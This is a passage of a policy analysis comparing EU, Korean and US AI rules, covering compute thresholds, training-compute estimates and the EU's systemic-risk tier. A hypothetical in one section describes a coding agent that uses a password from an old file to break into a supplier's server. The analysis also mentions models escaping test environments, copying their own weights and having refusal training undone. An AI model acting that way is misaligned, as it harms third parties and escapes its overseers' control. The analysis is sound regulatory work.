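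| Human supervision | Builds an emergency stop and sets criteria for intervention | Gives staff the tools and authority to intervene |
| Records | Keeps its own for five years | Keeps its own for five years |

A deployer that has not materially changed the system can use the developer's measures for the first three duties, but must adapt them to its own setting. It remains responsible for its own supervision and records.

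The guidelines also partly cover staff who only consult a chatbot. A system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority seriously reviews its output and makes the final decision, though some fields are exceptions.

This division of duties is harder to apply to agents. At the November 2026 seminar that Kim covered, the parliamentary researcher Jung Jun-hwa said that an agent can take many steps so quickly that investigators struggle to find the one that went wrong. Jung wants companies to keep records that let them reconstruct an accident. Jung also wants lawmakers to consider who is responsible when a model that was sound at delivery develops a fault after an update. Checking an agent's work afterwards may be too late to prevent harm, but approving every step removes much of the benefit of using it. Jung therefore suggests deciding in advance which actions need a person's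 approval.

### A coding agent that can break into networks

Suppose a company sells an agent that writes and repairs software by reading large programs, looking for errors and running commands. The same skills let the agent find a weakness in another organisation's network and break in through it.

The EU's list of high-risk uses includes neither repairing software nor breaking into computers. It does include critical infrastructure, but that entry covers safety components that help run the infrastructure, not a program used to attack a power grid. If the seller markets the agent for every kind of task, the draft guidelines could make it high-risk because customers might use it for hiring. The seller would then have to consider foreseeable misuse as part of its risk management. But a competitor could sell an equally capable agent only for programming and have no high-risk duties.

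A criminal who buys the agent to carry out a break-in has changed its use, but not to a listed one, so Article 25 does not apply. Even if it did, the criminal would be unlikely to prepare the technical documentation it requires.

The agent might also break in without a criminal's involvement. Suppose a programmer asks it to fix a failed connection, and the agent finds a password in an old file and uses it to enter a supplier's server. The definition of misuse does not easily fit, because it concerns how people use a system and the programmer was using the agent as intended. If the intrusion seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, it would meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. But the reporting duty for AI systems applies to providers of high-risk systems, and this agent is not high-risk. The developer of the underlying model has separate duties under EU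 law if the model is powerful enough.

Korean law treats the agent as a generative AI system, so the company offering it must disclose that it is generative AI and label its output. These duties would not prevent a break-in. The duties for high-impact AI could apply to a product for running power stations that contains the agent, but not to the same agent when an intruder uses it.

There is also a gap before release. The EU's high-risk duties begin to protect people when a provider sells a system or puts it into service, and Korea's definition of a deployer excludes internal use for experiments and testing. But an agent may be able to break into networks while its developer is still testing it, and it could escape the test environment or be stolen during that time.

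### The case for regulating use alone

Most of the harm people suffer from AI today depends on where someone uses it. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview says that most AI systems pose little or no risk, and cites hiring and public benefits as areas where people may be unable to tell whether a system has treated them unfairly. A language model that misreads a recipe it is summarising does no damage, but a family can lose its income if a benefits office relies on the same model's mistaken summary of their application.

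The organisation using the system also controls many of the factors that determine how much harm it does. A benefits office knows who its applicants are, can check whether the model makes more mistakes about some groups than others, and can give staff time to review its answers. The model's developer cannot do this for thousands of customers it does not know. A rule based on use also covers small programs such as the bank's credit scorer.

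Even hacking is legitimate in some contexts. A security firm that breaks into a client's network at the client's request uses the same techniques as a thief but has permission, and measuring a model's capabilities cannot show whether its user has permission. Supporters of regulating use can reasonably argue that punishing intruders protects useful security work better than restricting the tools does.

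This argument depends on the deployer following the rules, but in a deliberate attack the deployer is the attacker. An agent that gets into another company's server is also outside the setting its deployer controls. Punishment afterwards may be adequate for a stolen customer list, but not for an attack that shuts down hospitals. Some precautions are available only to the developer, such as changing how it trains the model or testing its abilities before release. Even if a thousand customers use an agent carefully, one who does not can still cause harm.

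One EU rule avoids part of this problem without measuring a model's general capability. The new ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material covers products sold for that purpose. It also covers products sold for other purposes if their design or capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The ban still applies only when a provider puts a system on the market or into service, or when someone uses it to make the material. A similar ban for hacking would be difficult to write because legislators can describe a forbidden image, but the same break-in may be a crime or a test that the network's owner ordered.

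## Counting training compute and what the count misses

A law that sorts models by capability could cover the coding agent that the EU and Korean lists leave out, if its developer used enough compute to train the underlying model. Checking this requires an estimate of the number of operations used in training, which is simple to calculate for most language models. Developers have more trouble deciding which operations to count, and experts disagree about how well the total predicts what a model can do.

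### Estimating the number of operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the computer makes a prediction with the model's weights and then works backwards from the error to adjust them. The prediction takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards takes about four, because the computer must calculate how the error depends on each weight and also on the signals that pass between the model's layers. That makes six operations per weight for every token:

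training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights and the few other numbers that training adjusts. If the developer trains the model on the same text ten times, that text counts ten times. The same rule gives 6 × 10^12 for the bank's credit-scoring program, with 100 million loan readings in place of tokens.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a fraction of the weights, so the developer should count only the active ones. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Putting the larger number into the formula would give 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too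 high and would wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

The table applies the formula to DeepSeek-V3, to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and to an invented model.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | EU threshold (10^25) | Korean and US threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
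| Invented model | 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

Meta and DeepSeek trained their models on almost the same amount of text, but Llama required more than eleven times as much compute because every token passed through all 405 billion parameters. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of training runs, also estimates the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

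A developer can check the result against its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Suppose the invented model's developer has 50,000 chips that each peak at 10^15 operations per second and average 40% of that. They would need about 69 days to perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If the records show that the chips ran for only three weeks, one of the estimates is wrong.

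The assumed 40% is the weak point of this method, since a developer that assumed 50% would get a total 25% higher. The European Commission lets providers use either method, or another one, if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the real figure was 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold. Many developers use less precise arithmetic to save time and memory, but this does not lower the count, because an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one.

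### Which operations count

The formula covers the main training run, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good attempts at tasks. They may also train it on synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote.

The AI Act counts the cumulative compute a developer uses to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. California's S.B. 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. New York and Illinois define a frontier model almost as California does, so developers there will probably count the same things.

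| Use of compute | EU guidelines | California's S.B. 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts unless the data is public | Not mentioned |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges into the new one | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training a stronger model whose outputs teach the new one | Does not count | Not mentioned |
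| Training a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Does not count | Not mentioned |

Korea's act refers to the cumulative compute used in training. The word "cumulative" suggests that later training also counts, but it does not make clear how to treat synthetic data or merged models.

The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, including samples that the developer throws away. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Synthetic data that is publicly available is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other internet data. Read literally, this exemption would let a developer lower its total by publishing the data it had generated, although most companies would not want to give that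 data to competitors.

Leaving out experiments can change which of two models appears to have taken more compute. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, counting only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The EU does not count experiments whose only benefit is what researchers learn from them, even if they learn how to train a better model with fewer operations.

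According to CSIS, a Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on models over the previous 12 months. Because of the yearly total, the bill could cover a company whose final training run was cheap but followed hundreds of expensive experiments.

### When another company changes the model

Under the EU guidelines, a developer's later training of a model counts toward that model's total compute. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a year later adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the model passes the threshold. The European Commission therefore expects providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute after release.

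A company that modifies another company's model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission again uses compute as the indicator, and the modifier normally becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A third is about 1.1 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3 and about 1.3 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B. A company could therefore use more compute to modify Llama than the EU's threshold for an entire model without becoming a provider under this test.

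The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes 2.2 × 10^20 operations on DeepSeek-V3 and 2.4 × 10^21 on Llama, so a fixed limit would be stricter for people who modify large models.

Modifiers who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute use a third of 10^25 FLOP instead if that model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. The Commission normally treats a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

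Few companies modify models on this scale today, and the European Commission says the rule is mainly for the future. Its *General FAQ* says the high limit is meant to spare most developers, and that those who exceed it need to document only their own changes.

The one-third rule measures the compute used for a modification, which can be a poor guide to its effect. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that people with those weights can often easily undo training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Doing so would normally take far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still treat the person responsible as a provider, since the third is only an indicator, but a modifier who relied on the compute calculation alone would see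 no reason to notify anyone.

### How many models pass each threshold

In May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. All of them would be above the EU's threshold, but only the first three would be above the American one.

These figures are best read as a minimum. An Epoch AI list that runs to mid-2025 had 33 models at or above 10^25, and 22 more that Epoch could not rule out. The later total is smaller, probably because it leaves out models for which Epoch has no numerical estimate. Epoch rated its evidence as "high-precision" for only nine of the 33, and it took only one figure, for Inflection-2, directly from a developer's announcement.

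For many of the others, Epoch estimated compute from test scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute is known. When Epoch tested this method on models with known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can easily move a model across a legal threshold. The mid-2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American threshold, whereas CSIS counts it above.

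Developers have often kept their compute secret. For 2023, Epoch AI had training-compute values for 44 of the 70 notable base models it knew of. Its May 2026 capability table has no compute figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest models of the time. Epoch's research summary still lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

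The same summary estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold every 17 months. Several newer models have therefore probably passed 10^26, though no one outside their companies can confirm it. Regulators probably know more than the public, at least in the EU, where providers above the threshold must report their estimates to the Commission.

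Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many notable models will pass 10^26 FLOP. Its three scenarios depend partly on how much the most expensive computing cluster will cost.

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
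| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

Epoch's median scenario had ten such models by 2026, but CSIS found three in May of that year. The available figures don't show whether companies trained fewer very large models than Epoch expected or stopped publishing enough information for outsiders to recognise them.

The EU's lower threshold will cover many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. The journalist Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update the threshold, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. According to its own guidance, the Commission must adjust the threshold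 when technological developments make this necessary.

### How well compute predicts capability

In their 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute was the best available measure for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a closer look, because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They also called it an imperfect proxy and did not want governments to choose safety measures based on compute alone.

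In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker argued that the link between more compute and more risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that legislators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Hooker considered the thresholds then in use shortsighted and likely to fail.

Later data supports parts of both arguments. The table below uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For scale, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are roughly eight points apart.

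| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 1/86 of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, and the two models score about the same. DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with a fifth of GPT-4's compute and scores 20 points higher. Yet GPT-4 is above the EU's compute threshold, and the two Chinese models are below it.

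Epoch calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and each recent score has a margin of error of several points. But even if Grok 4 used only a tenth of the estimated compute, it would still have used more than eight times as much as Kimi K2.5. Better training methods are the most likely explanation for the gap. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some people suspect Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

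Compute is a better guide to capability among models from the same period. Epoch's method of estimating compute from test scores relies on this. Its estimates are within a factor of 2.2 on average because Epoch fits its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. The method can be far off for an unusually efficient model. It estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which actually used 1.0 × 10^24. A fixed compute threshold has the same problem with efficient models, and the problem gets worse as training methods improve.

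### Gaining ability without more training compute

Distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model on a stronger model's answers, is one way to make a strong model with less compute. Suppose the hypothetical 500-billion-parameter model generates 2 trillion tokens of text for the student, which has 30 billion active parameters and also trains on 18 trillion tokens of other text. Training the student takes 3.6 × 10^24 operations. Generating the text takes another 2 × 10^24, because generation needs only two operations per parameter per token. The total under the EU rules is therefore 5.6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold because the 1.2 × 10^26 operations used to train the larger model do not count.

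New York's legislators tried to deal with this in an earlier version of the RAISE Act, which had a separate tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. The final text omits that tier. CSIS suggests the legislators recognised that naming one technique was a weakness, because a developer could make a small, powerful model another way.

People can also give a finished model more computing time. A model that works on a problem for longer can try several approaches and correct its mistakes, and none of this changes its training compute. The extra computing time can be cheap. In one of the AISI tests, a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens, which at the developers' advertised prices cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude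 Opus 4.6 and about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Tools also affect what a model can do. A model that can run commands can test an attack and fix what fails, while one that only writes text has to get the attack right without testing it. The European Commission accepts that tools affect capability. It advises providers who argue that a model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold is not among the most advanced to describe the tools they expect it to use. A provider whose model is below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission, even if customers later connect the model to powerful tools.

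AISI's results also indicate how long the strongest models keep their lead in hacking. In July 2026, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks it was nearly seven months behind, although AISI considers that comparison weaker because it used fewer tests. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

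Other testers also find a gap but describe it less dramatically. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind.

None of these tests gives the training compute of the GLM-5 models, so they cannot show whether a model below the EU's threshold of 10^25 reached that level. Epoch estimates 4.4 × 10^24 for the older GLM-4.7, and Z.ai could have doubled that and stayed under the threshold. If it did, a compute threshold would cover the companies that reach a dangerous capability first and miss some of those that reach it half a year later. Defenders can still use that half year to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a model that exploits them.

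A specialised biology model, such as one that designs proteins, could be dangerous if misused and still fall far below every compute threshold in force. When Epoch AI searched for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations, it found none that a developer had publicly disclosed.

Lowering the compute threshold would not bring a model built for a narrow set of tasks under the laws on general-purpose AI. The EU guidelines exclude a weather or chess model trained with 10^24 FLOP because it cannot generate language and does only a narrow set of tasks, and the same reasoning would exclude many protein models. The American state laws likewise require a foundation model to be general. None of the six laws adopted the separate, lower threshold that President Biden's executive order set for biological models.

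### Newsom's veto and the case for a first filter

Governor Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed S.B. 1047. In the passage that CSIS quotes, he warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology", and that smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous". He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, which are the criteria a law based on use would apply.

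Evidence since then supports Newsom's view of small general-purpose models more than his view of specialised ones. Models trained with a small fraction of Grok 4's compute have matched its general test scores. But the open-weight models that AISI and CAISI tested were still behind the strongest closed ones at hacking, so nobody has shown that smaller models are as dangerous as the strongest models available at the same time. On biology, Epoch's search shows only that specialised models are small, which is little evidence of how harmful they could be.

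Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this. To plan a training run, a developer needs to know the size of its model, the amount of data and the number of chips, so estimating the compute takes almost no extra work. The European Commission expects providers to make the estimate before the main run. It calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability but the most suitable measure at present.

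The working group that Newsom appointed after the veto reached a similar conclusion. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and mentions the number of users as another possible measure. It recommends that governments be able to change the thresholds over time and to replace compute with another measure if it stops working.

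A compute threshold used as a first filter only has to identify the models that need closer examination. If it catches harmless models, a regulator can test them and release them from the stricter duties. The filter works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because it gives nobody a reason to examine them. A draft of California's S.B. 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk. Legislators would still have had to pass another law before the state could regulate those developers, and the final act left out the reporting requirement.

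## The EU's tier for general-purpose models with systemic risk

The AI Act partly addresses capable models that fall below a compute threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model as having systemic risk, which puts it in the stricter of the Act's two tiers for general-purpose models. For most models, though, the compute estimate still determines the classification. A developer has to establish whether its model is general-purpose, and then whether the law treats it as one of the most capable.

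### Whether the model is general-purpose and on the EU market

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many other products. The definition sets no numerical threshold for these conditions, so the guidelines use 10^23 FLOP of training compute, together with the ability to generate language or turn text into images or video, as an indication that a model is general-purpose.

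According to the European Commission, 10^23 FLOP is typical for training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. By the usual formula, training such a model on about 17 trillion tokens would take that much compute. The figure is only an indication of whether a model is general-purpose, since a model above it may do too few things to qualify and one below it may be versatile enough.

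The duties also depend on whether the provider has placed the model on the EU market, which includes giving it away. Internal use counts too, at least if the model is essential to a service for other people in the EU or affects people's rights there. A company could therefore keep its best model in-house, use it to run a service for EU customers, and still have to comply. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope.

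The Act excludes models used only for scientific research and development. It is less clear whether this exclusion would cover an unreleased model that a commercial developer uses to build its next product.

### High-impact capabilities and the 10^25 presumption

A general-purpose model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as models improve, but the Act also presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and that threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. The Act therefore still presumes that GPT-4, released in 2023, matches the most advanced models.

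Article 51 also allows assessment by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Under a literal reading, a model could enter the upper tier on its test results alone. However, the Commission does not expect providers of models below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or meet the extra duties unless it has designated their model.

High-impact capabilities alone may not place a model in this tier. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the model must also present a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. That definition requires a significant effect on the EU market because of the model's reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. On this reading, a provider could admit that its model is as capable as the most advanced models and still argue that it poses no risk on that scale.

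Recital 111 weighs against this argument, because it says that a model should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission leaves some room for the argument by letting providers contest the classification of a model that would pose no systemic risk even without safety measures. Few developers of leading models could show this, because those models have become so good at hacking.

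The Commission treats every version a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the provider sells it under a new name. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so later releases from the same run may also get this extra time. Customers often cannot tell whether a new release qualifies, because developers rarely say which training run it came from.

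### Notifying the Commission and arguing for an exemption

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model's training compute passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Providers will usually know in advance, because the Commission expects them to estimate compute before any large training run. The hypothetical 500-billion-parameter model, for example, would pass the threshold on the sixth day of its 69-day run, but its developer could have calculated this from the training plan.

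The Act does not specify how firm a plan must be before a company "knows". A developer that has only budgeted for a training run might still cancel it, but one that has reserved the chips and fixed the size of the model and its data would find it hard to claim that it did not know.

The provider can contest the classification with evidence that its model does not match the most advanced ones. This is most likely to succeed for an older or inefficiently trained model. A provider generally cannot rely on its safety measures, such as training the model to refuse help with cyberattacks. The European Commission reasons that the model still presents the risk, even if such measures reduce it. That seems right for open-weight models in particular, since users can often remove the refusals.

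Contesting the classification does not suspend the duties. They apply from the moment the model meets the condition, and end only if the Commission accepts the provider's arguments. A provider that notifies the Commission early may have only forecasts of what its model will be able to do. The Commission can therefore consider later evidence, and its decision can set conditions for reassessing the model.

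### Designation and the criteria in Annex XIII

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for the upper tier or poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission then decides whether to change the model's class.

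Annex XIII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, contains seven criteria that the Commission must take into account:

- The number of parameters. This is a weak guide for mixtures of experts.
- The quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens. Well-chosen data can make a model more capable without more compute.
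- The compute used for training. The Commission can also work from estimates of the cost, duration or energy use, which helps if a developer has not disclosed its compute.
- The types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences. The Commission compares the model with the state of the art for each type.
- Benchmarks and other evaluations of capability. These include how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use.
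- Its effect on the EU market through its reach. The Act presumes a high impact once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.
- The number of registered end-users.

The annex does not weight these criteria, and Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment. The European Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". The Commission can therefore consider abilities that training compute does not measure when it designates a model.

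The last two criteria concern how widely a model is used. The Commission may designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so a widely used model might qualify even if it is no longer among the most capable. Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, give bias as an example of a risk that grows with use, whatever the model's capability. They propose counting the people who interact directly with a model and setting reporting thresholds to limit the burden on providers.

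Counting registered users can give quite a different result. One business might build a model into an app with ten million users, and people who download an open-weight model may never register with its developer. A model also doesn't enter the upper tier automatically when it gains its 10,000th business user, because the Commission still has to designate it.

### How a model below 10^25 could be brought in

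Suppose the coding agent that can break into networks runs on a model like Kimi K2.5. The model generates language and was trained with well over 10^23 FLOP, so it is very likely general-purpose. Its training compute was below 10^25 FLOP, so its provider does not have to notify anyone. The Commission would have to designate the model to bring it into the upper tier, based mainly on the model's test results, its ability to work without supervision and the tools it can use.

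The Commission would have a reasonable case for including a model in this tier if it matched the most advanced models soon after their release. It would have more difficulty with a model that reached the same level half a year later, as open-weight models have tended to do in hacking. The definition of high-impact capabilities requires a model to match the most advanced models of its day, and the later model could do serious damage without meeting that requirement. The Commission might then have to base its decision on the model's impact instead.

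The Commission would also have to know about the model. A provider whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission and has good reason to seek an exemption, but a provider whose model is below it has no reason to volunteer for more duties. The Commission therefore depends on public test results, the scientific panel and its own investigations to find efficient models that it ought to examine.

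Before the Commission can designate a specialised biology model, the model must qualify as general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A scientist gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it predicts the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, while the two larger ones are available only through an online service with safety filters.

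Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They call these judgements subjective and did not test them experimentally. Other researchers they cite doubt that today's biological tools add much to the real danger, partly because an attacker would still need materials and a laboratory.

The legal question is whether ESM3 is general enough. Three passages help the case for including it:

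- Recital 98 says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision, should count as general. (In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting parts of its own training data.) The smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters.
- Annex XIII names biological sequences as a type of input or output that matters for designation.
- Recital 110 includes lower barriers to developing biological weapons among the systemic risks.

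The guidelines strongly suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. They treat language as the sign of generality because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. ESM3 does not use human language, and the guidelines exclude even a model that generates song lyrics as speech if it can do little else. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in any meaningful way.

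The mention of biological sequences is probably the best evidence offered of what legislators wanted, but it is not conclusive, because they may have been thinking of a general-purpose model that can also handle biological data.

Qureshi and colleagues give the downloadable version's training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, on 771 billion tokens, but the usual formula gives only 6.5 × 10^21 for its 1.4 billion parameters. The higher figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the downloadable version is also far below the 10^23 indication.

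Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission interpret "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3, and preferably also revise the guidelines. It could do both without new legislation, because the guidelines are not binding and call for case-by-case assessment. Amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose would be more robust, but would take much longer.

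### What the upper tier adds, and how it treats open-source models

Providers of ordinary general-purpose models mainly have to document them and respect copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk must also look for dangers and reduce them. Open-source providers are exempt from some documentation duties, unless their models are in the systemic-risk tier.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open-source or not |
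|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluations, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
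| Tracking and reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protecting the model and its infrastructure from attack and theft | No | No | Yes |

In adversarial testing, people try to make the model behave dangerously. To count as open-source, a model needs a free licence that lets others use, change and share it. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and may not charge for the model.

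An open-source provider in the upper tier has to do most of its safety work before release. Once it has published the weights, it cannot recall them, and protecting them from theft no longer achieves anything.

The duty to report incidents partly fills the gap that the rules on high-risk systems leave for the coding agent. If the agent caused a serious incident and its underlying model was in the upper tier, the model's provider would have to report it. The European Commission also expects providers to report serious security breaches, including the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control.

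Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which has a chapter on safety and security for the upper tier. The European Commission asks providers that have not signed the code to report how they intend to comply. Besides imposing fines, the Commission can evaluate models and restrict access to them, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

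### The dispute over updating the threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, which it adopts itself but which the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The AI Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold.

In February 2026, an internal document suggested that the Commission was considering changing the threshold that year. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), summarising press reports of the document, described a delegated act on the threshold as "tentatively scheduled for 2026". Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex, in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, that the Commission had meanwhile put off work on further criteria for designation.

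By April the plan looked less certain because the Commission had still not committed to an update. Bertuzzi saw this as an early test of whether the Act could adapt without becoming unpredictable for companies. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have published a delegated act changing the threshold or a decision designating a model.

Some of those who want the threshold updated would lower it, and others would raise it. As developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute, the threshold would have to fall to keep covering them. But the number of models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is growing quickly, and the Commission can examine only a limited number, which is a reason to raise it.

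The choice depends on what the threshold is for. A high one is enough to find the first models with a new ability, while a low one is needed to cover every model that later acquires it. Estimates for individual models show what each change would do:

| Threshold | Would cover | Would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | Kimi K2.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-5, Grok 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| 10^25 (current) | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-5, Grok 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 |
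| 5 × 10^25 | GPT-5, Grok 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B |
| 10^26 | Grok 4 | All the others |

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would match Korean and American law and remove older models such as GPT-4 from the tier. It would probably also remove GPT-5, which was among the strongest models when OpenAI released it, though the estimate of its compute is speculative. Lowering the threshold far enough to include Kimi K2.5 would also bring in many weaker models, whose providers would have to argue for their exclusion.

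The Commission has asked outside experts to research alternatives. In October 2025, its science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), published six of their studies on how to classify general-purpose models, covering compute, capability and reach, among other things. The studies do not represent the Commission's position.

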